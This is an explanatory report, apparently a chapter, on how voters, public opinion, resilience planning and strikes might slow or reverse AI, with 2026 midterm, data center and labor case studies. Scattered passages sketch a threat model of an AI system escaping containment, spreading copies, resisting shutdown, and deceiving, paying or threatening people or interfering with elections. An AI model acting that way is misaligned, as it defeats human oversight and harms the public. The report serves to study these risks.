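Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise against a change they dislike. He expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

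The pause on data centers in Texas and the boycott of ChatGPT suggest that he is right to expect resistance, though neither did much to reduce the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect it to weaken as automated surveillance makes protest easier to suppress. Both views could be right if people resist early, while companies and states still need them. Conflict could also speed up the process, because a government that fears unrest has more reason to automate its police.

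The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the argument about culture but argues that the convincing versions of the scenario require either misaligned AI or a small group of people gaining most of the power. If AI systems reliably served their owners, the owners could use them to manage their investments and protect their interests. The remedy would then be better alignment and fairer ownership, and there would be no need for a separate theory of gradual disempowerment.

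Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems can each follow their instructions while the institutions they make up drift away from what people want. They add that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to oversee. People can also keep formal ownership long after they lose influence. For example, British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the comparison also supports Jedlička's view.

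A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, asks why modern economies already support so many people who don't work. One reply is that workers care about their children and parents. That reply weakens if almost nobody's work is needed, because no large group with bargaining power would be left to speak for the rest. The "shell game" in the title is the habit of assuming that some other institution will solve the problem. For instance, an economist might expect the government to redistribute income, without asking why it would still want to.

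The step from needing people less to serving them less is probably the weakest in the argument. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive oil wealth, but not that they would survive if people's work became unnecessary.

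### Keeping a way back

Gruetzemacher argues for reducing the harm that a shutdown would do, starting with supplies of food and medicine and with backup power. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable, and a hostile AI system would have less reason to count on their hesitation. He considers this preparation politically easier than pausing AI development and thinks it can begin immediately.

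Perez wants the law to plan for failed attempts to stop AI, so he proposes redundancy and fallbacks that don't depend on AI, alongside duties to keep systems stoppable. Independence from AI matters because a hospital whose backup scheduler runs on another company's model could lose its main and backup schedulers at once, through a shared flaw or a stop order that covers every frontier model.

Kapoor and Narayanan also favor resilience, though they are much less worried about rogue AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They prefer it to restrictions on AI companies because it spreads defenses across society instead of relying on one chokepoint. They first proposed it mainly for catastrophes, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*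 extends it to more diffuse harms. They think governments have invested little in it because it takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a few companies can take only a single order.

A useful fallback doesn't have to replace everything that AI does. The hospital network in the example could cover its urgent patients by training five more coordinators to work by hand:

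*(20 × 20) + (10 × 10) = 500*

People can also recover a skill they have neglected. By 2006, the US Navy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It resumed about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. It could resume because textbooks and experienced navigators still existed.

Competition discourages preparations such as practising without AI, since a hospital that pays for practice has higher costs than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work against their own proposals too, which include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and a tax on AI revenue to pay for human participation. The more such a rule costs companies, they expect, the harder companies will try to get around it. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan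 for preventing gradual disempowerment. Regulators could at least remove the cost disadvantage between competing hospitals by requiring all of them to practise. American hospitals already have to test their emergency generators every month, and regulators could similarly require a regular shift without AI.

Fallbacks are easiest to maintain during adoption, when the staff and procedures they need still exist. Under dependence, training and drills can restore some lost skills, as the Navy's experience suggests. Under delegation, people would also need their own sources of information, or they would have to rely on the AI systems' advice about whether a drill was safe. Under displacement, a fallback might keep a hospital open, but it wouldn't make companies or the state need people again. Only arguments support the claims about these last two phases. In the fast scenario, fallbacks can't stop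 an AI system in any phase, but they could reduce the harm from cutting the power or the internet after copies have spread.

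## Can voters and public opinion change course in time?

Most of the other ways to stop or reverse AI depend on a government willing to use them. Voters can replace a government that isn't, but this takes many steps. Enough people have to worry about AI for candidates to campaign on it, and those candidates have to win and take office. They then have to pass a bill, and either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. An agency then has to write detailed rules before officials can make a company change or stop a model. Public opinion can also work faster, because politicians and companies sometimes respond to it without waiting for an election.

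### The American timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach at Hugging Face. |
| July 23, 2026 | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress. |
| November 26, 2026 | The bill is still in committee. |
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress begins, and bills that haven't passed lapse. |
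| November 7, 2028 | Voters choose the next president. |
| January 20, 2029 | That president takes office. |

The new Democratic majority is large but can't pass most laws alone. Democrats will hold at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026) and at least 259 of the 435 House seats (The New Republic, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to five Republican votes there. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which could require 12 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

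President Trump prefers to let AI companies regulate themselves, so a strict federal law may have to wait for his successor, who takes office in January 2029, two and a half years after the breach. If useful computing power multiplied by about 9.5 each year, as in the earlier estimate for a world without a chip halt, developers would have nearly 280 times as much as they had at the time of the breach.

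A law also takes time to come into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Congress can act much faster after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. A new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature, and its members plan to do both. Senator Ed Markey predicted so many subpoenas that technology executives would have to "plant new forests", as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Hearings can't stop a model, but they could reveal warning signs that a company has kept secret.

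### How much did AI affect the midterms?

In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Three quarters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that most Republicans also opposed a data center nearby.

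Other polls suggest that AI matters much less to voters. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October survey in which fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote. In a Gallup poll, AI and data centers ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Both sets of figures can be right because the questions differ. A voter asked only about data centers may well call them a major factor but still put food prices first when asked to rank all the issues.

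Democrats also had strong advantages that had nothing to do with AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed local data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. That is consistent with the issue winning votes for Democrats, but some people may have turned against data centers because the candidates they already liked opposed them.

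The race that most strongly suggests AI influenced voters was in southern New Jersey, where residents had fought a large data center for months. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican who had supported the project, won by 17 points in 2024 and then lost by three. But Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Mississippi, a state Trump had won by 20 points, to a candidate who campaigned on living costs and health care, so a swing that large could happen without a local fight over a data center. AI probably added to the Democrats' victory and may have decided some close races, but nothing so far shows that it gave them control of Congress.

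Opposition to data centers is also a poor guide to what people think about controlling AI. When asked in the August survey to explain their opposition, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with quieter data centers and lower electricity bills, without gaining any power to stop a model.

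### What the campaign money bought

Two rival networks of AI donors tried to shape the new Congress. Public First, backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules that override state laws. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit, updated for the result in Mississippi.

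| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59 percent) | 41 or 42 (85 to 88 percent) |

In an early count, Leading the Future had 41 winners, with two races undecided. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, its candidate in one of those races, has since lost, so the total can reach 42 at most.

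Leading the Future's higher success rate says little about its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. If a group's money has no effect at all, the number of winners it can expect is just the sum of its candidates' chances. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance:

*(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.5) = 42.8 winners out of 48*

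That is 89 percent, a slightly higher rate than Leading the Future's. A group that backed 17 candidates, each with an even chance of winning, would expect 8.5 winners, or 50 percent. Measuring the money's influence would require estimating how each candidate would have done without it.

The contested races are more informative, and the money often failed in them. In a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the autumn, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

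By then, both networks had largely pulled back from close races. From records available in late October, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their ads also largely avoided AI, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), so even a win in a close race wouldn't show that voters had chosen one AI policy over another.

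Money for safe candidates can still buy access to people who will be in Congress for years. Leading the Future mainly wants to prevent strict laws, which is easier than passing them because 41 senators can usually block a bill. But some of the candidates it supports may take positions it opposes. The group spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

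### Forty votes against data centers

Local ballots gave the clearest result on November 3. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Counts vary slightly, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 restrictions passing and one failing.

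Many of the measures were decided by wide margins. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters approved a ban in Edgewater, Florida, and 82 percent did in Alhambra, California. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens started more than half of the measures, and the industry and its allies reportedly outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

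The Cato Institute is more sceptical of the results. It points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio alone, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to rules about zoning and approval. It also argues that companies will build elsewhere, citing Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Cato generally opposes restrictions on technology, but the details support much of its argument. One measure in Maine lasts only 180 days. The strictest measures, though, include a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can lift, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

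Many of the measures apply only to sites above 25 megawatts. A site just below that limit could power roughly 2,000 eight-chip servers and their cooling, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays.

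State law often protects projects that already have approval. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined 2,300 megawatts, or about 6 percent of the 38,000 megawatts that companies expected to open by 2027. National Law Review adds that limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable, so the votes could help the companies that built first. For now, local refusals mostly determine where data centers go, but builders would have fewer alternatives if hundreds more places refused them.

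### Faster than an election

Politicians who fear losing can change course before anyone votes. The governor of Texas called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but later put a pause on data centers there three months before an election.

States can also legislate while Washington is divided. They considered more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute. Boondoggle's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) reports that Democrats took at least five governorships from Republicans and gained full control of several state governments. Cato worries that one state's law could become a national rule in practice. A developer might find it simpler to train every model to the strictest state's standard than to maintain separate versions, which would help people who want stronger controls.

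Companies can respond to public pressure within days. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of face recognition to police within a week of each other. None of them depended much on that business, so the restrictions cost them little.

Public pressure can also keep a model running. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who were attached to the old model complained, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it in February 2026. If millions of people came to rely on a model for company or advice, a government that ordered it shut down might face similar pressure.

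### South Korea's AI textbooks

A case from South Korea shows how voters can reverse an AI policy and how a veto can delay them. The government planned to introduce AI textbooks, which adapt lessons to each pupil, in schools in March 2025. Many parents and teachers objected, partly because they worried about screen time, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition.

In December 2024 the opposition-controlled National Assembly voted to strip the programs of their status as official textbooks. The acting president vetoed the law in January, although the government agreed to let schools decide whether to use them in the first year. In June voters elected a new president from the opposition. The Assembly passed the change again on August 4, and this time it became law. Schools could still use the programs, but only as extra material.

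The reversal came quickly because the country happened to hold an early election, after its previous president was removed for declaring martial law. Without that election, the veto might have held until 2027. Schools could also easily do without the programs, because they had only just begun using them and still had paper books.

### Could AI change the voters' minds?

Voting is a check on AI only if people form their opinions independently of it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than debate champions at changing minds and better than professional canvassers at raising donations, though the donation result doesn't show that AI can change how people vote.

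In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, about 2,300 Americans talked with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around ten points. The AI persuaded people mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

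The effect on an election depends on how many people talk to such an AI. If one voter in ten does, and 3 percent of those switch from one candidate to the other, then 0.3 percent of all votes move and the margin changes by 0.6 points. Van Drew would still have lost. If every voter consulted an AI with the same bias, the margin would change by six points, and he would have won. Even a change of that size would not have reversed the vote in Edgewater, where opponents needed to win over more than a third of the ban's supporters.

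The Cato Institute finds that AI disinformation disrupted neither the 2024 election nor the 2026 midterms, despite many warnings. This is reassuring about fake videos and false stories, which other people can see and correct, but it is weaker evidence about private conversations with AI, which leave little public trace. Rival campaigns can also use persuasive AI against each other, and their efforts may largely cancel out. The danger is greater if most people get their political information from a few AI systems that share a bias, intended or not.

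If a government came to need its citizens as little as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it could also ignore what they voted for without having to change their minds.

### How long votes can make a difference

An election can't stop a contained system that is about to escape, though earlier public pressure can lead to better laws and more careful companies. Once a system is out of scope, the damage may stir public concern, but the months after the Hugging Face breach are direct evidence that a new law can be slow to follow. After copies have spread, even a law passed in seven weeks would probably come too late to contain them, and it would still depend on other means to reach them. An entrenched system might threaten voters or interfere with elections. The claims about spread and entrenched systems are based on argument rather than direct evidence.

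In the gradual scenario, voters have years to act, and they have the most influence while AI is being adopted. They can reverse a policy in this phase, as with South Korea's textbooks, but the American ballot measures show that a popular restriction may have little effect on the technology. Once people depend on AI, a shutdown would hurt voters, so many might vote to keep a system they distrust. The return of GPT-4o is a small sign of this.

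Under delegation, voters and officials would rely on AI to find out whether a policy was working. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI could influence their judgment, but no study has tested whether this would stop voters from correcting course. Under displacement, people could still vote out a government, but its replacement would need them just as little, a conclusion based only on argument.

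## Can workers stop AI by striking or refusing?

An employer can start losing money on the day its workers stop working, so they can apply pressure without waiting for an election. How much this could slow AI depends on who stops. The staff of AI developers train the models and keep them running. Other workers make the chips, build the data centers and supply the electricity. Many more, such as scriptwriters and dockworkers, don't help make AI but do jobs that it might take over.

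### What a strike costs the employer

A strike works by withholding labor that the employer needs. The employer loses sales, the strikers lose wages, and each side hopes the other will give in first. If AI can do some of the strikers' work, the employer loses less and can hold out longer.

Suppose all 1,000 workers at a firm go on strike. The firm normally takes in $1 million a day after paying for materials, and spends $400,000 of that on wages. If every worker contributes equally and the AI costs nothing to run, then

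*daily cost of the strike = normal income × (1 − share of work AI can do) − wages saved*

| Share of the strikers' work that AI can do | Income lost per day | Wages saved per day | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $400,000 | Loses $500,000 a day |
| 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 | Loses $100,000 a day |
| 90% | $100,000 | $400,000 | Gains $300,000 a day |

With these numbers, the strike stops hurting the firm once AI can do 60 percent of the work. American law also lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay, so a strike could speed up the automation workers fear.

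But workers rarely contribute equally. Suppose AI can do the work of 900 people, but the firm can't run without the other 100, who are technicians. A strike by everyone would still cost the firm $600,000 a day, but the firm could double the technicians' pay for $40,000 a day and lay off the other 900. Partial automation can leave a few workers with more leverage than before and everyone else with none.

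### The staff of AI developers

OpenAI's employees have made the most effective threat so far, which was to quit unless their board reversed a decision. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of them signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal as a director. The employees had little to lose by leaving because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and OpenAI could not have replaced nearly its whole staff. The company agreed to take Altman back the day after the letter appeared.

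Because staff could turn the same threat against a halt, their leverage helps to slow AI only if enough of them want it slowed.

In July 2026, many employees of AI developers said in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the world might need to slow AI development. They warned that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had more than 1,200 signatures the day after it was published, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison reported 1,324 by early August, but Perez found 1,293 in mid-September, so the organisers had apparently removed some names.

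Nolan points out that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They also didn't threaten to stop working. Several of them run the companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter is therefore good evidence of concern inside the companies but little evidence of whether employees would defy their managers.

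Even very worried employees may stay. thezvi quotes Drake Thomas, a signatory at Anthropic, who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse at roughly 40 percent. Someone with that view might still keep the job to make the work safer, or because a less careful person would otherwise take it.

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. The White House stated its position most clearly in September, in response to Amodei's later call for a slower pace. Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* reports that President Trump blamed a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. His adviser David Sacks told the companies they could slow down without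 anyone's permission.

Other officials were less dismissive. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pushing for closer scrutiny of the industry. The US–China dialogue announced that month is perhaps the closest thing to what the signatories wanted, but there is no evidence that their letter caused it.

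### Refusing military work at Google

Google's employees have done more than sign letters, mostly over military uses of AI. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let its contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the Pentagon has used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

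Workers have had less success since. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. More than 600 employees then opposed a deal letting the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", but Google made it anyway, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, October 2026) describes the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who objected to such contracts. A company can replace one engineer far more easily than OpenAI could have replaced 700 people.

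Employees at the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, are trying to form a union. In May, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members there who voted backed the attempt. After talks with management failed, that union and another, Unite, applied on November 12 to the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on December 1 that about 1,200 employees would soon vote, and that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

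Some DeepMind staff have also considered a "research strike", in which they would stop work expected to significantly improve products such as Gemini. This could delay Google's next model while people kept watching the current ones. A complete walkout would be riskier because it might include the engineers who notice faults and shut systems down. But a research strike in London alone would leave DeepMind's other offices working and could help Google's competitors.

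If staff at all the leading developers went on a research strike together, none of the companies would fall behind the others by slowing down. No union covers them all, and American labor law protects strikes over pay and conditions much more clearly than strikes over what a company builds. Workers' leverage may also be short-lived. Anthropic already credits Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI research, under human supervision. As that share grows, managers could keep more experiments going without the strikers.

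### Strikes at chipmakers

On the night of April 23, 2026, many workers at the South Korean company Samsung Electronics attended a rally over pay and then skipped the overnight shift. Samsung is the world's largest maker of memory chips and also runs a foundry business that makes chips for other companies. According to union figures reported in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026), foundry output fell 58 percent and memory output 18 percent during the eight-hour shift. Samsung declined to comment.

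The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* attributes the difference in lost output between memory and foundry lines largely to automation. Memory lines make large quantities of a few standard products and need little intervention once they run smoothly, while foundries make many different designs and need skilled people at more steps. The worst-hit foundry line lost 74 percent of its output, while one memory line lost only 3 percent. One night is too short to tell how long the automated lines would have run without maintenance, but the pattern broadly fits the bargaining example.

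The union then planned an 18-day strike by nearly 48,000 members. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung feared a complete shutdown. A shutdown of that length would have lost about 5 percent of a year's production, plus any production lost during the restart. Analysts quoted by the market research firm TrendForce expected a disruption of 3 to 4 percent for DRAM, the memory that chips use while computing, and 2 to 3 percent for NAND, which stores data. Losses of that size could raise prices and delay new data centers, but chips already installed would keep working.

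South Korea's government would not risk even this. Associated Press' *Samsung’s union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management* reports that the prime minister warned of up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion) in economic damage, and officials threatened to use emergency powers. Those powers would have paused the strike for 30 days, according to Turning Point's *Samsung Union Puts Strike on Hold as Members Vote on Draft Agreement* (2026). A court also ordered the union to keep enough people at work to prevent damage to equipment and materials. The labor minister helped the two sides reach a deal on May 20, the evening before the strike was due to begin.

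The union for Samsung's chip workers wanted 15 percent of operating profit for bonuses and got 10.5 percent, according to The Standard's *Handful of Micron workers strike in Taiwan*. The workers used their leverage to gain a larger share of the money from AI, and they now earn more when developers buy more memory. A campaign to halt chip production would have to persuade them to give up that extra income.

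Employers can also divide chip workers. More than 2,000 people at a Taiwanese plant owned by Micron, an American memory maker, planned to strike on October 22. The day before, Micron reached an agreement with the union at its larger Taiwanese site, and only a handful of people walked out. Wilkins (2026), in *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars*, calls the walkout the first strike in the history of Taiwan's chip industry. Workers at the smaller site later rejected the agreement and kept the option of another strike.

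A much smaller number of construction workers can delay future capacity. In June 2026, a strike by South Korean ready-mixed concrete drivers disrupted work on new Samsung and SK Hynix factories, according to *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026). A strike by power workers could affect chips already running, but it would also cut off homes and hospitals, and data centers would switch to their generators. Many countries restrict strikes in the electricity supply to protect the public.

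### What writers and dockworkers won

Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, studios could not credit AI as a writer, force writers to use it, or use its drafts to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios also had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. The contract didn't forbid studios to use AI, and it left open whether developers could train models on writers' scripts. In December 2024 the writers' union complained that studios had done nothing to stop technology companies from training on those scripts.

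The rules bound the studios until the contract expired on May 1, 2026, so writers had to bargain over AI again. The rules also couldn't guarantee anyone a job. Television writing jobs fell 42 percent in the season affected by the strike, mainly because studios were making fewer shows.

The writers' strike lasted so long partly because studios saved money while they weren't producing anything. Warner Bros. Discovery initially saved about $100 million in cash, though it later expected the writers' and actors' strikes to reduce its earnings for the year by $300 million to $500 million.

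Port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts offered dockworkers a 62 percent raise over six years after only three days of a strike in October 2024, because cargo piled up immediately and nobody else could unload it. In January 2025, under the threat of another strike, the employers agreed to keep a ban on fully automated equipment and to add workers when they introduced certain semi-automated machines. That contract runs until September 30, 2030.

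Writers and dockworkers both won these terms while their employers still needed their labor. When a contract expires, the next one will depend on what machines can do by then. Even a strong contract covers only one industry and doesn't restrict the companies developing AI. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most people whose jobs AI might take have no such contract.

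### Which workers keep their leverage longest

In the contained phase, developers' staff could halt a training run by refusing to work on it. The 2023 threat shows how quickly staff can influence a company, but they have not yet used that power to stop a model. Once a system is out of scope, a walkout could remove the people needed to shut it down. After copies have spread, they no longer depend on the developer's staff, and a strike at a chip factory would not stop existing chips. An entrenched system might still need people to repair power lines and replace hardware. Those people could refuse, but the system might deceive, pay or threaten them. The claims about these last three phases are based on argument.

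In the gradual scenario, the strikes by writers and dockworkers are direct evidence that workers can restrict automation during adoption. Under dependence, strikes by chip and power workers would hurt more people, so governments would be more likely to forbid them, as South Korea threatened to do. Under delegation, AI systems could run much of the research and help managers work around a strike. Under displacement, employers would by definition no longer need most people's labor. No event has tested what would happen in the last two phases.

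Workers lose their leverage one occupation at a time, as AI learns to do their jobs. Staff at AI developers have the most direct control over AI today, but they may lose it early because AI already does much of their programming. The people who build and repair chip factories, data centers and power systems will probably keep their leverage longest, because they do skilled manual work in places where robots can't yet do it. This ranking is an inference from what AI can do now, and rapid progress in robotics could change it.
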